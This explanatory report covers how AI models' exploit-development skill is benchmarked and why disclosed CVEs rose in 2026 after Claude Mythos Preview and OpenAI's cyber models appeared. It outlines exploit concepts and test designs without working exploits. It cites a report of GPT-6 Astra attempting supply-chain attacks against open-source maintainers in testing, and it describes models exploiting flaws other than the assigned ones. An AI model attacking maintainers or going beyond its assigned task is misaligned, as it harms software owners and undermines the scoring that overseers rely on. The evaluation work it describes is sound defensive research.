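# Measuring AI's ability to exploit software, and the 2026 rise in disclosed vulnerabilities

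## What is being measured, and what happened in April 2026

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to make it do something its owner did not authorise. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to do this. Security researchers have looked for vulnerabilities for decades by reading code and running automatic testing tools, and since about 2024 they have also used large language models. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them without human help after the first instruction. Over the following months the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record rose steeply.

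Two kinds of data help show how good AI models have become at exploiting software. In controlled tests, researchers give models flawed programs and score how far each model gets towards a working exploit. Researchers also count the vulnerabilities that organisations publicly disclose each month, though these counts depend on the people and rules involved in handling software flaws as well as on any model.

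### Finding a flaw and using it

Suppose a program asks for the user's name and sets aside memory for twenty characters, but the programmer forgot to check the length of the answer. If someone types thirty characters, the last ten overwrite whatever the program was storing in the neighbouring memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who controls exactly what is written where may be able to take control of the program.

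Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the same kind of flaw to distinguish two skills. Vulnerability discovery means finding a previously unknown flaw, which in this example is the missing length check. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working exploit, in this case by working out which thirty characters to type. A crash is usually the easiest result for an exploit to achieve. Arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker can run any code they choose on the target, is among the worst results for the owner and is the only result that earns the top score in several tests.

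An attack requires both finding a flaw and crafting an input that exploits it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes cases where Mythos Preview found flaws but did not produce a working exploit. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to handle video, but the researchers thought the flaw would be hard to exploit. It also found remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. After several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did take full control when the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine, by combining two, three or sometimes four flaws.

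One person can find a flaw and another can write the exploit for it. Once a flaw is public, an attacker can skip discovery and focus on writing an exploit to use against machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws of this kind.

A defender can repair a flaw without writing an exploit, but a working exploit helps by proving that the flaw is real and showing how bad it is. Anthropic's researchers might have concluded from the source code that a standard protection would block any attack on one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Mythos Preview's exploit showed that the protection did not apply there.

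### How a flaw becomes a public record

The software's maker or an outside researcher may find a flaw, with or without an AI model. An outside finder normally reports it privately to the maintainer, the company or volunteers responsible for the software. The maintainer checks the report and writes a fix, called a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) describes the convention that the finder withholds the details for 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, until about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

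The public record of a disclosed vulnerability is called a CVE, after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the international programme that keeps the list. Each CVE describes one vulnerability and has a unique identifier. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised by the programme, may assign and publish one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first chance to assign a CVE to the CNA whose scope best fits the flaw, often the product's maker. If the maker is not a CNA, MITRE, the US non-profit that acts as the programme's secretariat, will take the request. It prefers requests from the maker but accepts them from the finder when the maker refuses or does not respond.

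A CVE can be reserved, published or rejected (CVE Program, 2020). A CNA can reserve an identifier while the flaw is still secret. Once it has disclosed the flaw, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. It can later reject a record that turns out to be a duplicate or to describe no real vulnerability.

Several of the programme's rules affect any count of CVEs:

- Two flaws that a maintainer could fix separately should get two CVEs, while several products that share the same faulty code must share one.
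- A CNA that cannot decide whether something is a vulnerability should lean towards assigning a CVE.
- A CNA should assign a CVE whether or not a fix exists.
- The description must not credit any person or tool, and credits elsewhere in the record are optional, so a CVE need not reveal whether an AI model found the flaw.

Most records also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which reflects factors such as the complexity of the attack and the access the attacker needs beforehand. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. A serious CVE is one in either band. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, warns that CVSS measures severity, not risk. A flaw scored 9.8 endangers very few people if hardly anyone runs the affected program. NIST used to routinely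 add a second score, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that in April 2026 it stopped doing so where the CNA had already supplied one. Severity ratings therefore now depend more on the judgement of the CNA, which is often the company whose product has the flaw. The change came in the same month as the Mythos Preview announcement, which complicates comparisons of serious CVEs before and after the announcement.

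The final paperwork is quick, and nearly all the delay comes earlier, while people check the report, write the fix and hold back the details. Anthropic reports that high or critical flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch. At that pace, a flaw that an outside researcher finds on 1 April would be fixed by about 15 April and fully disclosed by about 30 May. Without a fix, the convention would put disclosure at 30 June. A maker that finds a flaw in its own product can move much faster, since it controls both the fix and the announcement, and the CVE Program does not impose a disclosure timetable. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a public dataset of CVEs, groups its monthly totals by publication date, so a jump in one month may reflect searching done that month or a season earlier.

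### The spring of 2026

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations early access so they can find and fix flaws before others get models of similar strength. The launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the networking and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

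The credits matter because more searching finds more flaws with any model. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. The runs found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. At that price, $100 million would pay for about 5,000 searches of the same size.

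By launch day Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model worked "autonomously" in the sense that researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability, and left it to read, experiment and report. People still chose the targets and built the set-up, and for some of the browser exploits they worked with the model afterwards to make the result more severe. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet, so the researchers withheld the details. For some of them they published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of documents that will let readers check later that Anthropic had those documents on 7 April.

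Several partners had been using the model for weeks before it was announced on 7 April. Epoch AI notes that this early work may have added to the CVEs published in March, so the announcement date is not a clean cutoff for comparing CVE counts before and after the model came into use.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Chris Meserole (2026) argued that the latest models continued a trend that had been visible for nearly two years. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He cited an AI agent that found and patched a flaw in the database SQLite during a 2024 government challenge, 15 previously unknown flaws that Berkeley researchers found with models in the spring of 2025, and roughly 20 that Google's Big Sleep agent found that summer. He added that scores on a software-engineering test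 had risen about as fast as forecasters expected.

By contrast, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call Mythos Preview a "step-change" and write that its exploits concerned them most. Much of the disagreement goes away when discovery and exploit development are treated as separate skills, because discovery can improve steadily while exploit development jumps. Meserole's real-world cases are mainly cases of discovery, and Anthropic had written in March that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

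OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with strong security skills, on 23 April. On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained this first version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. In OpenAI's demonstration, ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit for a published flaw, but the same model writes one for a user vetted under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. Refusals can therefore lower a model's test score even when it has the skill to do the task, and relaxing them can lead to more findings without any gain in skill.

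Four days later, on 11 May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* quotes the launch post, which describes Daybreak as combining OpenAI's models, its coding agent Codex and outside security companies. Epoch AI's dataset dates OpenAI's partner programme to 7 May, the date of the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) treated Daybreak as a direct rival to Anthropic's effort.

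Part of Daybreak was already running by then. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that Codex Security, a tool that scans code for flaws and proposes fixes, had been in research preview since March and had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by 22 June. Any attribution of the later rise in CVEs to Mythos Preview has to account for this overlapping effort.

On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, accounted for 400 of them. Epoch AI counted about 3,200 serious CVEs published by all CNAs in May, so most of the 10,000 had not yet been published as CVEs.

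Anthropic gave fuller figures for a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical, though outside reviewers did not uphold every one they checked. By that date, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers. Maintainers had patched 75 of those, and 65 had public advisories. The company said the number was low partly because most of the 90-day windows were still open, and partly because maintainers had shipped some patches without announcing them. It also conceded that it was adding to the load on an overworked system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

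Access kept widening after that. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, and released a successor model, Claude Mythos 5, a week later. OpenAI released a full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, this time more capable as well as more permissive. It announced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). In October, Anthropic said that Glasswing members would move into a broader, three-tier access programme.

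To score models' ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into an index called the Cyber-ECI, which places models on a single scale. Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit development. In June, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was not saturated, meaning that models already scored so near the real maximum that the test no longer separated them. That gap is a large part of why people turned to CVEs. The monthly number of serious CVEs roughly tripled between April and November 2026. But CVE counts don't directly measure ability, because a model could become much better at writing exploits without adding any CVEs, and a company could add hundreds by paying for more searches with a model it already had.

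## Designing and scoring an exploit-development test

A controlled test avoids the main weakness of CVE counts because researchers can hold almost everything fixed except the model. They take flaws that maintainers have already patched, rebuild the vulnerable version in an isolated environment, set every model the same task and check the result automatically. They still have to decide which flaws to use, what to tell the model, which protections to leave on, what counts as success and whether to give partial credit. These decisions can greatly change a model's score. In one of the tests below, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of 41 flaws but gained full control with none of them, so it could have scored 66% or zero depending on which result the designers counted as success.

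University researchers led the work on three of the most widely used tests. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) requires models to find an input that crashes a program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts from a crashing input and requires models to gain full control. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits the route to full control into 16 steps and scores each one.

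The earlier example, a program that sets aside room for a twenty-character name, would be a different task in each benchmark. In CyberGym, the model would get a description of the missing length check and have to produce an input that crashes the program, such as a thirty-character name. In ExploitGym, the model would get that input and have to work out which thirty characters would give it control of the program. In ExploitBench, the model would get the patch that added the length check and earn credit for each stage it reached, from running the faulty line to taking over the program.

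### Which flaws to use

All of CyberGym's 1,507 flaws come from projects covered by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs large numbers of random inputs to find crashes. OSS-Fuzz keeps the crashing input for each flaw and tracks when a patch stops the crash, so the test has known results to score against. The flaws are spread over 188 projects, and the median codebase has about 390,000 lines. The test covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, so it doesn't measure the ability to exploit other kinds of flaws, such as faulty login logic or weak cryptography.

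ExploitGym tests models on 898 software flaws: 520 in ordinary programs (userspace software), 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in V8, the engine that runs web pages' JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. This mix determined which model ranked first. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws in total and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, but GPT-5.5 exploited more of the kernel flaws, 22 to 12, so it would have ranked first on a kernel-only test.

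Within V8, models also did better on flaws reported by people than on flaws found by automated testing. Wang, Schiller and colleagues suggest that people tend to report flaws with a clear security impact, while automated tools also find crashes that have none.

Lee and Brumley used only 41 flaws, all in V8. They wanted a hard target, and V8 is hard enough to exploit that Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit for each of these flaws. Mythos Preview gained full control with 18 of the 41, or 44%, but the small set makes this score imprecise. If the 41 are treated as a random sample of V8 flaws, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, compared with about 2.5 points for the same model's score on ExploitGym.

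### What to tell the model

CyberGym's standard version gives the model the source code from before the patch and a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words. A harder version gives only the code, and easier ones add the patch itself or the location of the crash. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws with the code alone, about 9% with the description, and more in the easier versions. The version with the patch resembles the situation of an attacker working from a newly published fix.

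ExploitGym gives the model a description of the flaw, the source code, the compiled program and a crashing input, but by default withholds the patch. ExploitBench provides the description and the patch but no crashing input. Some of its patches include a test case that triggers the flaw. Lee and Brumley chose to leave the patches intact, so the lowest steps on their ladder partly measure whether a model can read a patch.

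In both tests, then, the model knows that a flaw exists and has a good idea where it is, so neither score measures discovery.

The published accounts of ExploitGym differ on whether all models received the same instructions. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that all models had identical prompts. Wang, Schiller and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file, but they don't measure its effect. Some of Mythos Preview's lead of 37 tasks could therefore come from the extra instructions.

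### Which protections to leave on

Modern software has defences that make flaws harder to exploit. One common defence loads the program at a random place in memory each time it starts, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. V8 also has a sandbox that isolates the memory holding a web page's objects, so corrupting one of them does not immediately give an attacker access to the rest of the browser's memory.

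ExploitGym's main scores come from runs with such protections off. Wang, Schiller and colleagues then turned them on and reran the tasks each model had solved. Mythos Preview fell from 157 successes to 45, GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21, GPT-5.4 from 54 to 3, and the other four models to zero. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grew from about 1.3 times as many successes to 2.1 times as many. The scores with protections on may be a little low, because models did not retry tasks they had failed with protections off.

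Switching protections off produces enough successes to compare weaker models and lets researchers measure what each defence contributes. Lee and Brumley object that this changes the ability being tested, and they ran ExploitBench on V8 in its normal release form with every protection on. Cheng and colleagues compare the top ExploitBench score to taking control of one browser tab, and an attacker would have to do more to take over the computer.

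### What to count as success

Wang, Shi and colleagues score CyberGym by building each program with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program with an error report as soon as it misuses memory. The model succeeds if its input sets off a sanitizer in the unpatched version but not in the patched one. The second condition ties the crash to the assigned flaw. The test takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a crash shows only that the flaw is real and reachable.

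To pass ExploitGym, a model must get much further. It must submit a freshly generated secret string that it can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to confirm that the model used the assigned flaw. ExploitGym also excludes some easy routes to the secret, such as programs whose normal input is a script that can already run commands, because a model could read the secret there without exploiting anything.

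Both of these tests are pass or fail. ExploitBench instead tests for 16 capabilities, which Lee and Brumley call flags, grouped into five tiers. For three models, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each earned at least one flag in a given tier, counting the best of three runs without coaching.

| Tier | What the model must show | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
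|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the code that the patch changed | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Its input triggers the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | It can manipulate memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | It can get at memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | It can redirect the program or run code of its choice | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

Mythos Preview would look moderately better than GPT-5.5 on a test that only measured triggering flaws, but would lead 18 to 0 on one that counted only arbitrary code execution. GPT-5.5's single success in the top tier was a redirection that fell short of arbitrary code execution. Tiered scoring also separates models that a pass-or-fail test would score the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 never achieved code execution either, but it triggered only 5 flaws.

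Lee and Brumley check the steps with random values that change on every run. For example, to test whether a model can read memory it shouldn't, the grading program hides a random number there and checks whether the model's code returns it. A flag counts only if the code passes in three rounds with different memory layouts. This makes an AI judge unnecessary, but the method is specific to V8 and gives no credit for an exploit that works only some of the time. Lee and Brumley accept that a secret string is better suited to ExploitGym, which measures how many flaws lead to any kind of code execution.

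When a test gives partial credit, readers can't tell from the overall percentage alone how many complete exploits a model built. All 16 flags have equal weight, so a model that triggers every flaw and builds nothing further gets 5 out of 16, or 31%. A model that does everything except run its own code gets 94%.

The percentage also depends on how the scorer combines several runs. Epoch AI plots the average share of flags across runs. Suppose a model earns eight of 16 flags in each of two runs, with four in common. Its average is 50%, but it has earned 12 of the 16 flags, or 75%, at least once.

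*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), by other researchers, later applied the same idea to the Linux and Windows kernels. It introduced KEX-bench, which stops at five intermediate steps. The checker inspects the kernel's state, so a crash or a model's own report of success is not enough.

Two other tests define success to suit other kinds of software. CVE-Bench has 40 real flaws in web applications. Success is usually a single event, such as reading a protected file or copying a database. Lee and Brumley cite a top result of 13% and argue that such tasks have no intermediate steps between failure and success. SCONE-bench, from Anthropic and its research fellows, uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. The model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it, and its score is the amount it steals in a simulation, converted to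 dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

In the version that Cheng and colleagues ran in May 2026, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts for $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. A dollar total is easy to understand, but one contract that holds a lot of money can outweigh several contracts that are harder to exploit.

### Scores, costs and human comparisons

Scores on CyberGym rose from about 20% to more than 80% within a year. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects published results, listed scores for seven models, all reported by the models' own developers. The later figures for the other two tests come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model it released in September.

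| Test | Scores at first publication | Later scores | Average cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | GPT-5 22.0%; Claude Sonnet 4 17.9% | June 2026: Mythos Preview 83.1%; GPT-5.5 81.8%; GLM-5.1 68.7% | About $2 (2025 models) |
| ExploitGym | Mythos Preview 17.5%; GPT-5.5 13.4%; GPT-5.4 6.0% | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra 42.4%; Claude Fable 5.1 30.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%; Claude Opus 5 22.0% | $35 (GPT-5.5) |
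| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview 62%; GPT-5.5 34% | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra 100%; GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%; Claude Opus 5 70% | $204 (Mythos Preview); $51 (GPT-5.5) |

GPT-5 scored 22.0% on a 300-task subset of CyberGym with extended reasoning switched on. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported the first ExploitBench scores from the public leaderboard, which are averages of 9.90 and 5.51 flags out of 16.

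GPT-6 Astra's 100% combines the model's results from five attempts at each flaw, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis from the software security company Socket. Part of the gap between 62% and 100% therefore comes from different scoring. OpenAI's table also omits Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reports substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both tests.

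By the spring of 2026, CyberGym and the other older tests were too easy to separate the strongest models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked similar on those tests, and that the gap became visible once ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out. Several members of the CyberGym team have since built a successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which includes 920 software flaws and tests whether a model can find a flaw, trigger it and then write the patch.

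Harder tests cost more to run. In 2025, a full CyberGym evaluation cost about $3,000 per model with extended reasoning off. At the average prices in the table, running GPT-5.5 once on every ExploitGym task costs about $31,000, and running Mythos Preview three times on each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws costs about $25,000. Few academic groups can afford that for every new model, which is one reason developers produce so many of the scores themselves.

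Accounts differ on who ran the Claude models for ExploitBench. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran them and passed the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits and had no part in the measurements.

There is much less evidence comparing models with people than comparing models with each other. For CyberGym, Wang, Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which security experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Those experts worked on different flaws, so the figure is only a rough guide to CyberGym's difficulty. ExploitGym has no measured human baseline, though people had already written exploits for some of its kernel flaws.

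ExploitBench relies on expert opinion about particular cases to compare the model with humans. For one 2023 flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview produced one that worked almost every time. Lee had discussed the plan it used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, describes the model's skills as comparable to a trained specialist's. Nobody timed specialists on the 41 tasks to test that description, though it may well be right.

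Mythos Preview's 123 runs without coaching cost about $25,000 and produced working exploits for 18 flaws, or about $1,400 each, compared with Google's bounty of $10,000. The comparison is rough because a reward is only loosely related to the work involved, and it goes to the first person to succeed, who can't learn from anyone else's published solution.

According to Bugcrowd's summary, GPT-5.5 bypassed the V8 sandbox about half the time, but in the paper it got outside the sandbox on at most 2 of the 41 flaws in any set-up. The summary's figure may come from the 22 flaws on which GPT-5.5, with coaching, built tools *inside* the sandbox.

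### When the model uses a different flaw

Old software usually has more than one flaw, so a model may exploit an easier one than the flaw it was assigned. This happened often in ExploitGym. Mythos Preview captured the secret string on 226 tasks but used the assigned flaw on only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 captured it on 210 and used the assigned flaw on 120. Without the second check, the gap between the two models would have been 16 tasks instead of 37.

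When the model turned to a different flaw from the one assigned, it had usually found a more useful one nearby. Occasionally it rejected the assigned flaw as useless and searched for another. Wang, Schiller and colleagues consider this a notable ability, and it arguably takes more skill than the task required. But it spoils the comparison between models and doesn't help a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is.

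ExploitGym uses an AI judge to check successful attempts. Two of the researchers compared their own verdicts on 58 of these attempts with those of two judges. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them every time. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, but wrongly passed 2 of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. For most models, both judges scored every attempt and people settled the disagreements. Only the Claude judge scored the runs that Anthropic carried out, including Mythos Preview's. If it wrongly passed unrelated exploits at the same rate in those runs, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be false, which is too few to change the ranking.

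CyberGym's comparison with the patched version serves the same purpose with less effort. It caught 759 inputs that still crashed the program after the patch. Of these, 35 also crashed the latest version of the software, and the researchers traced them to nine previously unknown flaws.

ExploitBench compares against the patched version only when scoring the tier for triggering the flaw, so an exploit that uses another flaw in the same version of V8 could still earn the higher flags. Socket describes a task in which GPT-6 Astra failed with the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one. Running each finished exploit on the patched version would expose many substitutions like this, because an exploit that still works there can't depend on the patched flaw.

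### When nobody can exploit the flaw

Many flaws can only crash a program. If a pass-or-fail test includes such flaws, every model fails on them, and the highest possible score is below 100% by an unknown amount.

Nobody has a working exploit for every ExploitGym task, so the number of exploitable tasks is unknown. As of May 2026, the models tested had together solved 239 of the 898 tasks, counting some longer runs. At least those 239 were therefore exploitable, but the status of the other 659 was unknown. If OpenAI used the full set, GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4% would be about 380 tasks, which would mean that at least some of those 659 were also exploitable.

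Experts cannot reliably sort these cases in advance. One ExploitGym task came with an input that crashed only a debugging version of V8, while the normal version reported a harmless error. GPT-5.4 still turned it into code execution, but could not do so with the protections back on.

The scoring also treats giving up the same as failing. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. It averaged 14 minutes per task and solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. Some of Opus 4.7's decisions to stop may have been correct, but scorers can't credit them without an answer key.

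The most reliable way to ensure that a test's flaws are exploitable is to use ones that someone has already exploited. Some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks do this, since they come from a Google programme in which researchers submit working exploits. But published exploits may end up in a model's training data. Partial credit also helps, because a model can earn the lower flags even when a flaw can't be exploited further.

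### When the model has seen the answer

Every flaw in these tests is public, and many have detailed write-ups online. A model trained on those write-ups may reproduce a solution that it could not have worked out on its own.

The usual check is to compare a model's scores on flaws that became public before and after its training data ends. Wang, Shi and colleagues did this for four models on CyberGym and found no statistically significant difference. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones. With only 142 newer flaws, a drop of that size could easily be chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real effect. It also covered only models from 2025. CyberGym's newest flaw dates from April of that year, so the benchmark may have no flaws newer than the training data of the models that now score above 80%.

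ExploitBench's changing random values block the simplest kind of copying. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, which a model might copy from a write-up or from its own earlier run, and none of them earned credit for it. A model can still use a memorised general approach to a flaw and rebuild the details. Lee and Brumley saw models use known techniques, much as human researchers do, and they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

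After GPT-6 Astra's perfect score, OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, according to the launch page.

The fall from 100% to 39% is not a reliable measure of how much of the original score came from memory, because the tests differed in other ways. The new flaws may be harder. The scoring also seems to differ. The 100% pooled the best of five attempts, while 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, so the new figure must average over several attempts or include partial credit. GPT-6 Astra also used two previously unknown flaws during the new test, so it was not relying only on the flaws it had been given. It still did much better than its predecessor on the new set, whose flaws are unlikely to have been in either model's training data.

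SCONE-bench also uses recent cases, with 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, when the newest training data ended. Recent tasks are the best available defence against memorised answers, but they are scarce, and they stop providing that defence as soon as developers train a new model on more recent data.

### When the task itself is faulty

A model can also fail because the test's designers made a mistake. CyberGym's descriptions began as the notes that programmers wrote when they fixed each flaw. Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite these notes and discard tasks whose notes were too vague or covered several fixes at once. People checked 300 of the results and found that the filter was right 96% of the time. If the remaining 4% is typical, about 60 of the 1,507 tasks lack information that the model needs. This matters a good deal when comparing two models at 83.1% and 81.8%, which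 differ by only about 20 tasks, though it hardly matters when the best score is 20%.

Scoring can also go wrong when the official patch is incomplete. In 18 CyberGym cases, a correct answer would still crash the patched version and so count as a failure. The researchers found these cases by looking for crashes that closely resembled the original one, and they replaced the patched version with a later, fully fixed one.

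Some of the software flaws used in ExploitGym had no crashing input, so the designers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the missing inputs and inspected each one by hand. The inspection guards against faulty inputs, but this part of the test contains only flaws that a Claude model could trigger, which may slightly favour other Claude models.

Tasks can stop working over time, because a program rebuilt with newer components may behave differently. Lee and Brumley therefore fix the version of every component, so that rebuilding the test later produces essentially the same program.

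### Using live targets instead

All of these checks are needed because a score on known flaws reflects recall as well as skill. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, takes a different approach in a test called FrontierCyber. The model gets real software or hardware and a concrete goal, with no planted flaw or prepared route. Depending on the task, it may have to find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic set-up.

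In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on Easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on Medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, the top category. The challenges have no published complete solutions, so the improvement supports the view that GPT-6 Astra's gains on the public tests reflect more than memory.

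The difficulty labels are less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The challenges have no answer key, so the designers have to guess how hard each one is before anyone has solved it.

Live targets also make a test hard to repeat. Responsible testers report any new flaw a model finds, and once it is patched, the next model faces a different target. Irregular dealt with this by running both models on the same snapshot of the benchmark. But as details of the snapshot's flaws become public, later models can learn them, and the test gradually goes back to measuring performance on known flaws.

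## Running the models: attempts, token budgets, versions and cheating

Two evaluators can give the same model the same tasks and report very different scores. One may allow a single attempt at each task while the other allows sixteen. The 100% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, for instance, pooled five attempts at each flaw. One evaluator may also cut runs off while the model is still making progress, or the two may be testing different versions of the model under the same name.

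### How many attempts

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, so pass@1 is the single-attempt success rate. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt at every task, and that the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts at a task then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

By this formula, a model that succeeds 10% of the time scores 72% at pass@12, because the chance that all 12 attempts fail is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28%. A model that succeeds 30% of the time scores 99.7% at pass@16. A model that succeeds twice as often could hardly score higher, so a large *k* makes it hard to tell strong models apart.

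Real attempts are not independent in this way, because some tasks are beyond a model's ability and a model that misreads a piece of code once will often misread it again. In the extreme case, a model solves the same 10 tasks out of 100 every time and never solves the other 90, so its pass@1 and pass@12 are both 10%. A real model with a pass@1 of 10% would have a pass@12 somewhere between 10% and 72%, and working out the exact figure requires the results for each task.

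The benchmarks behind the Cyber-ECI use different values of *k*. According to Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports pass@1. Anthropic's SCONE-bench uses pass@8. OpenAI uses pass@12 for its capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, and pass@16 for its 15 simulated networks.

OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag task to calculate its pass@12 figure. If only one attempt succeeds, 75% of the possible sets of twelve attempts include it, so a task that the model solved 6% of the time could add 0.75 of a solved task to the total. OpenAI writes that it uses "the best set of rollouts", and if that means the most favourable twelve attempts, the task would count as fully solved.

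Pass@k is the better guide to the danger when an attacker can retry unnoticed, because one success is enough, but pass@1 is more relevant when failures set off alarms and the attacker may get only one attempt. A pass@12 score for one model can't be compared with a pass@1 score for another.

### How much text the model may use

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write on one task, usually including its private reasoning. A model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was close to a solution.

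AISI measured the effect on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks in a sequence of steps. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts without a login and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system and has 7 steps.

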